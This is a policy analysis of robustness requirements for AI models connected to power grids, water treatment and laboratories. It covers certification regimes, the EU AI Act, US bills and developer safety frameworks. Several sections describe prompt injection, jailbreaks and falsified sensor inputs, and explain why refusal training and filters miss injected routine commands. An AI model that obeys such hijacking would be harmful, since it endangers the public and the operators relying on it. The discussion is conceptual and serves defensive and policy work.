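# Robustness requirements for connecting AI models to critical infrastructure and scientific facilities

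## What is being connected, and what a robustness requirement would test

A robustness requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) in critical infrastructure lets an operator connect an AI model to a power grid, a water plant, a government network or a laboratory only after someone has shown that the model withstands deliberate attack to a stated level. It is meant to prevent physical harm. Such sites run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that drive pumps, breakers and valves. Someone who can manipulate a model with access to that equipment may be able to add the wrong dose of chemicals to a town's water or cut power to a district without breaking into the controllers.

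Utilities have used AI for years to make predictions and spot anomalies, according to a workshop report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce ordinary text, and AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out actions, are newer. Operators are now building integrations, which are connections that let a model read from or act on an outside system. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that operators are building these connections faster than they can be protected.

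### Integrations already running

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's high-voltage grid, uses an LLM-based assistant to review requests to take power lines and generators out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes the 2025 pilot, in which the assistant drew on past requests, operating procedures and public price data. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), written by an executive of the company that built the assistant, reports that it is now in daily use. More than 700 new outage requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. The assistant goes through the next day's 500 or more requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. It produces reports, alerts and answers to questions, and human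 reviewers make the final decision.

An LLM agent at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory goes further and moves equipment. The laboratory's Advanced Light Source is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, and its control system exposes over 230,000 variables. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports a demonstration in which a physicist typed one request in plain English. The agent looked up three days of archived settings, wrote a script, moved a set of large magnets through their range while measuring the beam, and plotted the result. Staff have configured the agent so that an operator must approve every write to the control system, because any interruption of the beam means losing at least half an hour and a wrong magnet setting can damage hardware. Berkeley Lab says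 other accelerators, fusion facilities and observatories are adopting the same software framework.

In chemistry, AutoLabs, which runs on an OpenAI model, turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) release *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). US policy favours more such systems through the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. The programme directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that will, among other things, power robotic laboratories, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The executive order behind the programme (White House, November 2025) also gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days to review federal laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments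 and the technical and operational standards such work needs. As part of the programme, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to build connectors between Claude and the department's scientific instruments.

The most deeply integrated system in the group uses no language model. K-water, South Korea's public water company, has put AI control into 43 treatment plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes sensors that measure the water's turbidity, acidity, temperature and conductivity. Every one to five minutes, conventional machine-learning models use those readings to set valve openings, doses of chlorine and of coagulant (the chemical that clumps dirt together), and equipment schedules. Visitors from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) describe the same arrangement at the company's Hwaseong plant.

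So the language models mostly read, advise or act only after approval, while older, narrower models adjust the valves. This division matches *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The guidance places predictive models near the equipment and LLMs mainly in the business network, and states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. The separation may not last. In October 2025 K-water announced that it would work with OpenAI on language models for the water sector and on frameworks for autonomous plant operation, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). K-water also plans to expand unmanned operation in steps,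 according to Park's *K-water AI-first Strategy* (2025).

### Four levels of connection

For a robustness requirement, it is more useful to sort these systems by what an attacker gains by controlling the model's output than by the part a human plays, as published schemes usually do. A control room assistant for a power grid can illustrate the whole range of these gains. One real design is eGridGPT, from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists handling floods of 1,000 alarms an hour among its uses.

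With **read-only access**, the assistant can search alarms, sensor values and outage records and display what an operator asks for. An attacker who controls it can leak the grid's layout and weak points or hide an alarm from the operator, but can't operate equipment through it.

**Advising an operator.** The assistant also recommends actions, such as switching out an overloaded line. A bad recommendation causes harm only if the operator follows it, and whether the operator catches the error depends on workload. An operator with few alarms can check a recommendation against the underlying readings, but one facing 1,000 alarms an hour is using the assistant because checking everything is impossible.

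**Acting within fixed limits.** The assistant can issue certain commands itself, such as raising or lowering a generator's output within a set band. An interlock enforces the band. It is a device or rule outside the model that blocks dangerous commands, whoever sends them. An attacker can then do no more damage than the worst combination of permitted commands would cause, provided that the engineers considered combinations when they chose the limits and that the model cannot alter the interlock.

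An assistant **acting freely** can send any command that a human operator could, without approval. Only the model's resistance to attack and the grid's own protective equipment can stop an attacker from using the assistant to operate the breakers.

Software already issues grid commands. In a one-county pilot in Zhejiang province, China, an AI dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five lines when solar output surged on June 12, 2026, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The article mentions no limits on the agent's commands, so it is unclear how freely the agent acts. A source quoted by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, says AI in China's grids mostly aids decisions.

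Real systems do not always fit one level. The Berkeley agent is an adviser under the scheme above because it prepares a command and a human releases it. But approving a page of generated code is harder than judging a one-line recommendation. A system can also change level while in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires that operators be able to reduce the degree of automation when something fails, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) accepts high autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Those conditions presuppose records that many operators lack. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without that information, a utility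 might not be able to tell an attack from a malfunction afterwards.

### Misuse and hijacking

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The term covers two kinds of failure, and a requirement that does not specify which kind could test for the wrong one.

In misuse, the attacker is an authorised user. The typical method is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards (the filters, access rules and monitoring around it) are meant to prevent. In hijacking, the user is honest and an outsider turns the model against them. The outsider may hide instructions in a document or message the model will read (prompt injection), corrupt the data it learns from, or feed it false sensor readings. *AgentVisor* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, makes much the same distinction, but calls an attack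 by the user "direct" prompt injection and an attack through poisoned material "indirect".

A model that resists one of these failures may still be vulnerable to the other. K-water's dosing models take numerical inputs and don't converse with users, so nobody can jailbreak them, but a false turbidity reading could still change the dose. Conversely, a laboratory assistant that takes in only its user's typed requests would give an outsider no document to poison, but a malicious user could still try repeatedly to jailbreak it.

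Most LLM integrations face both kinds of attacker, and the defences against them use different signs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests relies on the content of those requests. But an injected instruction to a grid assistant may be to reduce a generator's output, which operators do every day, so only its source is wrong. Stripping instructions out of incoming documents deals with injection but not with a malicious user who is entitled to give them. Neither defence would detect a falsified sensor value, because it contains no instruction.

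How much each failure matters depends on the site. A grid operator already has the authority to open breakers, so a jailbreak adds little to what a disloyal operator could do by hand, and hijacking is the larger worry. In a laboratory, both are serious. A person with a valid account could seek the model's help in making something hazardous, and the model may supply knowledge that person lacks. An outsider could also plant instructions in a paper or protocol that the agent consults while planning an honest scientist's experiment. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for chemistry, finds that the most consequential safety problem arises when such agents are connected to automated laboratory platforms, because they can then handle materials directly. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) concludes that an agent's proposals need a controlled path into execution.

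*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) argues that the standard collections of test attacks consist of generic patterns and omit attacks specific to automated research. It illustrates this with jailbreak-style requests in chemistry, biology and infrastructure, put to GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old, so their behaviour is weak evidence about current ones, but newer models do not close the gap in the test collections.

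### What a test would measure

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. If testers make 1,000 attempts to hijack the control room assistant and 20 produce a harmful recommendation, the rate is 2 percent. This is the assistant's average robustness over that particular set of attempts, and a different set could give a different rate.

Worst-case robustness is how well the system withstands the best attack that a specified attacker could find. Security engineers care about it because attackers choose their attacks. It can be far lower than average robustness. If one of the 20 successful attacks works every time, an attacker who finds it can ignore the 980 that failed, and the low average success rate doesn't protect the utility.

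A worst case is defined only once someone specifies the attacker. The attacker budget is the time, money, skill, access and number of attempts that the attacker is assumed to have. A model that resists a bored customer for an afternoon may still fail against a government team that has months and a copy of the model to practise on. Evidence comes mostly from red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed campaign shows only that those testers did not find one on that budget.

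An attack success rate also depends on how success is defined. At the advising level, success could mean that the assistant produced a harmful recommendation, or that an operator acted on it. At the level of fixed limits, it could mean that a harmful command got past the interlock. The same model can therefore have several attack success rates, depending on the system around it. The model itself can also change. Hellert and colleagues describe how the Berkeley agent can send its requests either to a model on the laboratory's own hardware or to one from an outside provider, and testing one of these models does not show how robust the other is.

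A robustness gate is a rule that forbids a connection until someone has shown a stated level of robustness. Most frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on the safeguards their models need as they become more capable, centre on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, such as give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, while a robustness gate concerns how hard it is to make the model misbehave in a particular place. K-water's dosing models control chlorine but would never come near a capability threshold. A frontier model that crosses several thresholds might only search old maintenance records at a utility. The two questions are more closely related in a laboratory, where a more capable model is more useful to a malicious user.

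### Five answers

The proposals for what to do about such connections fall into five groups.

- An outside body sets the level of robustness and certifies systems against it before anyone connects them.
- Developers decide which safeguards their models need, under their own frontier safety frameworks.
- Governments write the requirement into the contracts and authorisations for the systems they buy.
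- Operators limit what the model can touch, so that even a fully compromised model cannot do serious damage.
- Lawmakers add no new requirement and rely on the rules that already bind utilities and laboratories.

People disagree mainly about whether anyone can measure worst-case resistance well enough to base a legal permission on it. A certificate needs a meaningful number or finding, and access limits appeal largely to people who doubt that one is available. People also disagree about whether a developer's test result still holds once the model is connected to a particular plant, and after the next update. Supporters of access limits have to explain what protects an operator who follows bad advice, since an interlock stops only the commands that its designers foresaw as dangerous. Another disagreement is over who both knows enough to set the required level of resistance and has a reason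 to set it high. Requiring approval also has a drawback, because a utility that is waiting for it works without a tool that might have caught a fault that a tired reviewer missed.

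## The case for an outside body that sets and certifies the level

Supporters of an outside certificate want a public body, or an assessor that it licenses, to decide how much attack resistance an integration needs and to check it before the operator switches the connection on. They argue that the people a failure would hurt did not choose the risk, and that some of the harm would be permanent. They also argue that vendors and operators profit from connecting early but would bear only part of the losses from a successful attack. As precedent, they cite aircraft, reactors and medicines, whose makers already have to show governments that their products are safe before the public depends on them. If they are right, the companies that profit from a connection should not also decide how much resistance is enough.

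### The premises and their critics

One argument for an outside body is that households cannot consent to the risk individually, since they cannot choose their water company or inspect the software that sets the chlorine dose. Critics answer that households never agreed to the old controllers either, and that they benefit when a utility catches faults sooner. If missing consent were enough to require a certificate, critics add, a utility would need one for every pump. Supporters can accept most of this. They can still argue that when people cannot refuse a risk individually, a body accountable to them has to decide for them, as regulators do when they limit contaminants in tap water. That body can count the benefits when it chooses the level. The lack of consent is therefore a reason for an accountable body to set the level, but it does little to determine how strict that level should be.

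Damage is easier to undo at some sites than at others. Crews restore power within hours after most cuts, and an accelerator with a wrong magnet setting usually loses some beam time and perhaps needs a repair. For damage of that kind, a government could let operators connect models without prior approval and make them pay for what goes wrong. But nobody can recall a pathogen that has left a laboratory or contaminated water that a town has drunk, and a large transformer can take years to replace. Also, if 200 utilities connect the same model, an attack that works on one may work on all of them before anyone has learned from the first failure. These risks support requiring certification before connection for models that can move equipment or steer the people who do, but give little reason to require it for an assistant that searches old maintenance records.

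Politicians rely most on the premise about haste. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argues that "no industry gets to police itself." Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI with social media, where in his view Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Both are talking about AI developers. Utilities have a reputation for more caution, and the integrations now running partly support it. California's grid operator leaves the final decision on outages to its reviewers, and Berkeley's accelerator staff approve every write to the control system.

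Even a cautious operator can connect a model when the expected harm outweighs the benefit, because it weighs only its own losses. Suppose an integration saves a utility $2 million a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker uses it to do $500 million of damage, of which the utility would pay $50 million. The utility's expected loss is $0.5 million a year, so it connects. The total expected loss is $5 million a year, more than twice the saving. These figures are invented, and the conflict between the utility's interest and the public's disappears if the chance of attack is low enough or courts make the utility pay in full. Buyers also struggle to tell a robust model from a fragile one, so a vendor who spends an extra year on attack resistance may be unable to charge for it.

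The appeal to other technologies, as people usually state it, is the weakest of the four premises. Regulators of aircraft and medicines test for properties they know how to measure, in products that stay the same for years, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Most business software, including some used in sensitive places, goes on sale without approval, and American grid operators already work under mandatory cybersecurity standards. A supporter can reply that the older regimes also began with crude measures, and that an applicant who cannot measure a danger has a reason to wait. But that reply works only if the older regimes certify something comparable to resistance to attack, and they mostly do not.

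### What the existing numbers measure

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions in industry, such as shutting a valve when pressure gets too high. It sorts those functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously or often, each level corresponds to a range of hourly rates of dangerous failure.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
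|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The standard rates a function that acts less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, by the chance that it fails when called on. At SIL 3, that chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

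A failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators read as no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance on the rule bases this figure on accident history. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. New designs should do no worse, so all system faults together could cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic faults, and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion. A separate condition forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

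The derivation started from an accident record, but no comparable record exists of attacks on AI integrations. Even a long record would be a poor guide, because attackers change their methods once defenders adapt.

The arithmetic behind very low failure rates also does not work for attacks. Engineers reach rates like one in a billion by combining parts that fail independently. If each of two separate channels has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. Failures from worn bearings and cracked solder are roughly independent when the channels share no common cause of failure, but failures caused by an attacker are not. Suppose a utility has two copies of the same language model check each other's recommendations. An input that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other, so the second copy adds almost nothing and the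 probabilities cannot be multiplied. Attacks also do not arrive at a steady rate. A weakness causes no failures until somebody finds it, and then it can cause one on every attempt.

IEC 61508 applies numerical failure rates only to random hardware faults. A software bug is a design error, which produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, so for software the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing that become stricter with each level. The 2010 edition marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Aviation treats software in much the same way. Supporters of AI certificates can therefore fairly cite both regimes as precedents for certifying software without a measured failure rate. The precedent covers outside scrutiny of how a developer built and tested a system, but not a number that describes how well the system withstands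 attack.

### Certificates that name an attacker

Security certificates come closer to what a robustness gate needs. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, also has four levels, but it defines them by the type of attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 4 covers an attacker with sophisticated means, large resources, specific knowledge of industrial systems and strong motivation. Each level comes with a list of protections, and a certificate shows mainly that the product has them, which leaves open whether a well-funded attacker would fail.

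The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products such as the chips in passports and bank cards, rates how hard a product is to break. Independent laboratories try to break the product and score the easiest attack they can find, adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with restricted design documents (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4), scores 18. If that is the easiest known attack, the scheme's general scale rates the product as able to withstand attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential but not those with "moderate" potential. Bank card chips are scored on a separate scale for smart cards and typically have to withstand attackers with "high" potential, which requires a score of at least 31.

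Outside laboratories test chips for a stated level of resistance to an intelligent attacker before the chips go on sale, which shows that such a certificate is possible in principle. Still, the score describes the best attack that the evaluators found, and a cleverer one may exist. The scheme also depends on conditions that AI integrations lack. A chip's design is fixed, and evaluators have decades of shared experience with the ways of attacking it. An evaluation can also take many months, by which time a language model may be obsolete.

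### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only broad law that sets requirements AI systems must meet before they can be sold for use in critical infrastructure. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment before its provider, the Act's term for the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, may put it on the market.

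The term "safety component" narrows this a good deal. As adopted, the Act defined it as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. California's outage assistant would probably fall outside this definition if it were used in Europe, because it flags anomalies for reviewers, who make the decisions. K-water's dosing models seem clearly to fall within it, since a wrong dose can poison people. But a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres as examples. A company whose AI runs the plant could therefore argue that its system is not a safety component. Point 2 does not mention laboratories. "Critical digital infrastructure" means things like data centres, cloud services and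 internet exchanges, so an ordinary government office network is not obviously covered either.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life and to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, poisoned model components and deceptive inputs. This wording fits hijacking well but misuse badly, because an employee who jailbreaks the plant's assistant is an authorised user and arguably not a third party.

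The Act does not specify what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is appropriate. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 requires the provider to tell its customers what level it tested for and what level they can expect, but the provider chooses that level. A company that tested its system against 50 known attacks and one that hired specialists to test its system for six months could each declare what it did and argue that this was appropriate.

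An outside assessor could check that choice, but Article 43 doesn't require one for most of these systems. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, it prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. This procedure doesn't involve a notified body, the EU's term for an independent assessor approved by a member state. If the system is substantially modified, the provider must assess it again. AI inside products that already need outside assessment under other EU safety law, such as some pressure equipment, goes through that law's procedure instead. Authorities can inspect afterwards and impose fines. The shortest legal route to an outside certificate in Europe is a clause in Article 43 that lets the Commission extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure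 without a new law, after it has considered whether notified bodies have the capacity.

None of this applies yet. The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems under Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in products that fall under EU safety law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the political deal in May, lists critical infrastructure among the uses that moved to the December date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Utilities that connect a model in the next 12 months may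 therefore never face the assessment for it, although frequent updates could end the exemption.

Legislators postponed the rules partly because companies lacked technical standards for complying with them, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). In late 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish the main AI standards by the end of 2026. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The standards could in theory supply the missing number, but they are more likely to tell a provider how to choose and justify a level than to state one, because the same two documents have to cover exam-marking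 software, border control and water treatment.

### Certificates for models and agents

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have taken two approaches to the problem. One of these, ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use mathematical proof to assess the robustness of a neural network. In the simplest case, the assessor tries to prove that for every input within a distance ε of a given input x, the output changes by no more than a chosen amount δ. For example, if a dosing network reads a turbidity of 4.0 units, a proof might show that the dose changes by less than 5 percent for any reading between 3.8 and 4.2. This is a true worst-case result because it covers every value in that range, including any that an attacker would pick. The proof does not cover a false reading of 9.0. The standard leaves the choice of ε and δ to whoever commissions the assessment. Nobody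 has a good equivalent of "within 0.2 units" for sentences in a maintenance log, so the method suits a model like K-water's much better than a control room assistant.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) connects AI to functional safety, the field covered by IEC 61508. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs extra measures, and technology for which no known set of measures is enough. It also grades uses, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function down to AI that is separated from safety functions and cannot affect them. An assistant that advises operators while the protection system remains unchanged would fall near the lower end. Because the document is a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements for certifying a product. The committee has been turning it into requirements in a successor series,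 ISO/IEC TS 22440. Neither document states a tolerable attack success rate.

Private certificates already exist for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that pairs certificates with insurance, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. Accredited auditors check a company's controls each year, and testers attack the agent at least every three months, using methods such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. AI agents keep changing, so this schedule suits them better than a one-off approval would. AIUC-1 is also more relevant than ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate many AI companies hold, which covers how an organisation manages AI rather than how well its models resist attack. However, AIUC-1 is mainly a list of controls and tests, and does not set a maximum attack success rate for a power grid or a laboratory. The link to insurance gives someone other than the vendor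 a financial reason to care about the result, but an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so its incentive falls short in the same way as the utility's.

The most developed American proposal would have the government license private verifiers. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an "independent verification organization" would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, governance, risk monitoring and responses to the risks they find. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate, and could later revoke the licence if, among other things, new technology made the methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is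 hard to measure and outpaces any law, so a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work better than fixed rules.

The bill does state a level of a sort. It treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Because this test compares totals, it would let large benefits to a developer's customers make up for a danger to people who live downstream of a treatment plant, which the argument from consent objects to. The verifier would also have to define "outweigh" in testable terms, such as a number of expert hours that the safeguards must withstand.

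If developers can choose among competing verifiers, they may choose the most lenient. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and by revoking a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the flaw and the developer ignored its advice. That is a better incentive than most auditors have. But revocation comes only after a failure, and certification before connection is meant to prevent failures that cause permanent harm.

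### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but none is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ most in what must happen before a model is released.

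The FRONTIER Act requires the least at that point. Under the July text, a large developer must publish a framework that identifies the risk thresholds it has chosen, assess its models against them, and review the results when it decides whether to deploy. It must also report on a model before or at deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. House leaders referred the bill to committee on July 23, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. In November Trahan released a revised version that would serve as a federal floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

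Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (press release carried by Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The current review before release is voluntary, and five Democratic senators have complained that its standards for judging a model's risk are opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Licensing would not fix this unless the regulator also published the level it applies, because developers could otherwise be refused without knowing what they had to show.

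The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow emergency action against a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy argues that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

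All three proposals regulate developers and the release of models. Their central requirements are not designed to cover a utility that connects a lawfully released model to its pumps. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so it would not cover a small dosing network. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Using a hijacked assistant to black out one district would probably fall below that threshold. Adding a feature to a model can trigger a new assessment, but the examples in the text are changes that a developer makes, such as releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An earlier draft did name adversarial robustness, which the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, also from the Office of Rep.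 Lori Trahan, lists among the subjects on which a federal centre would write voluntary guidelines and standards.

Any of these gates would work only as well as the people running it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a gate relying on CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would bind only to the extent that the centre can test each new release. The institute adds that with about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for establishing its licensing office in a single line of the definitions. Industry has the opposite worry, and one critic of the June draft called its auditing regime "aggressive", according to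 the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Testing connections would be a much larger job than testing models. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and no agency could send a team of expert attackers to each. Aviation handles a similar problem by splitting approval into two steps. A manufacturer gets a type certificate for a design after exhaustive tests, and each aircraft then needs only a check that it matches the design and is fit to fly. An AI certifier could likewise attack one standard configuration, with a named model, a fixed set of permitted commands and a particular interlock, and let utilities adopt it after a short local inspection. The certificate would lapse whenever the vendor made a significant change to the model, and someone would have to decide which changes are significant.

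## Developers' own frameworks: safeguards tied to what a model can do

A model's developer is the first to know when the model has changed. It can also see attacks from any of its customers' accounts and repair every copy it hosts, often within days. A certifier who visits once a year can do none of this, so some people would let developers decide how much robustness their models need, under the frontier safety frameworks they already publish. But the developer would then choose the standard and judge its own result, and it would lose sales if the result were bad.

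Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

These frameworks began as conditional promises. A developer names a dangerous ability and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the developer adds safeguards before release, gathers evidence that they work, and watches for failures afterwards.

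### The 2025 standard and its seven criteria

In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" this ability, and Anthropic had to meet seven criteria to show that they were. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives its evidence for each criterion.

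| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model | A public summary of an internal analysis |
| Defence in depth | Several layers of defence, each able to catch what another misses | Training to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, later monitoring, rewards for reported jailbreaks |
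| Red-teaming | Attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tests by in-house and outside attackers |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to the danger | Filter changes that often take 1 to 10 days |
| Monitoring | It has specified in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable | A list of warning signs, with 30 days to investigate and correct a problem |
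| Trusted users | Customers with weaker filters are under equally good controls | Manual vetting and a watch for leaked credentials |
| Third-party environments | Models on a partner's systems meet the same criteria | Documents that it keeps confidential |

The criterion on third-party environments best matches the situation of a utility or laboratory, and it is the only one for which outsiders can see no evidence.

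Anthropic took "robust" to mean that it should identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to block every conceivable route or stop every attempt, as out of proportion to their benefits. It set no numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on how often AI helps people build such weapons, so it could not calculate how much protection was enough.

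After consulting outside experts, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The novice would therefore need a jailbreak that works on most questions in the field and leaves the model nearly as capable as before. Such jailbreaks were easy to find for most models at the time, but the new filters made them scarce. The few outside testers who succeeded needed tens of hours each, and Anthropic expected to notice and fix any jailbreak that became public. It concluded that a highly effective public jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It judged other routes unlikely, such as stealing the model or buying a jailbreak on a black market, but gave no figures for them.

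Testing is the weakest part of the argument. Outside testers had attacked earlier filters that were larger than the ones Anthropic deployed, so Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust. Still, the argument is specific enough for a critic to see which assumption to challenge, unlike a bare statement that the model is safe.

It does not carry over to a control room, though. One day in five to ten is between 37 and 73 days a year. Anthropic could accept that figure because the attacker it had in mind needs help for weeks, and a jailbreak that disappears after a day or two leaves the work unfinished. Someone who hijacks a grid assistant may need only one harmful command to go through. Anthropic wrote that its protection is lower against threats for which a small amount of help is enough. The filters also screen for weapons-related content, which a command to a generator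 would not contain.

### From fixed levels to a strong argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that language and separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December, keeps that separation.

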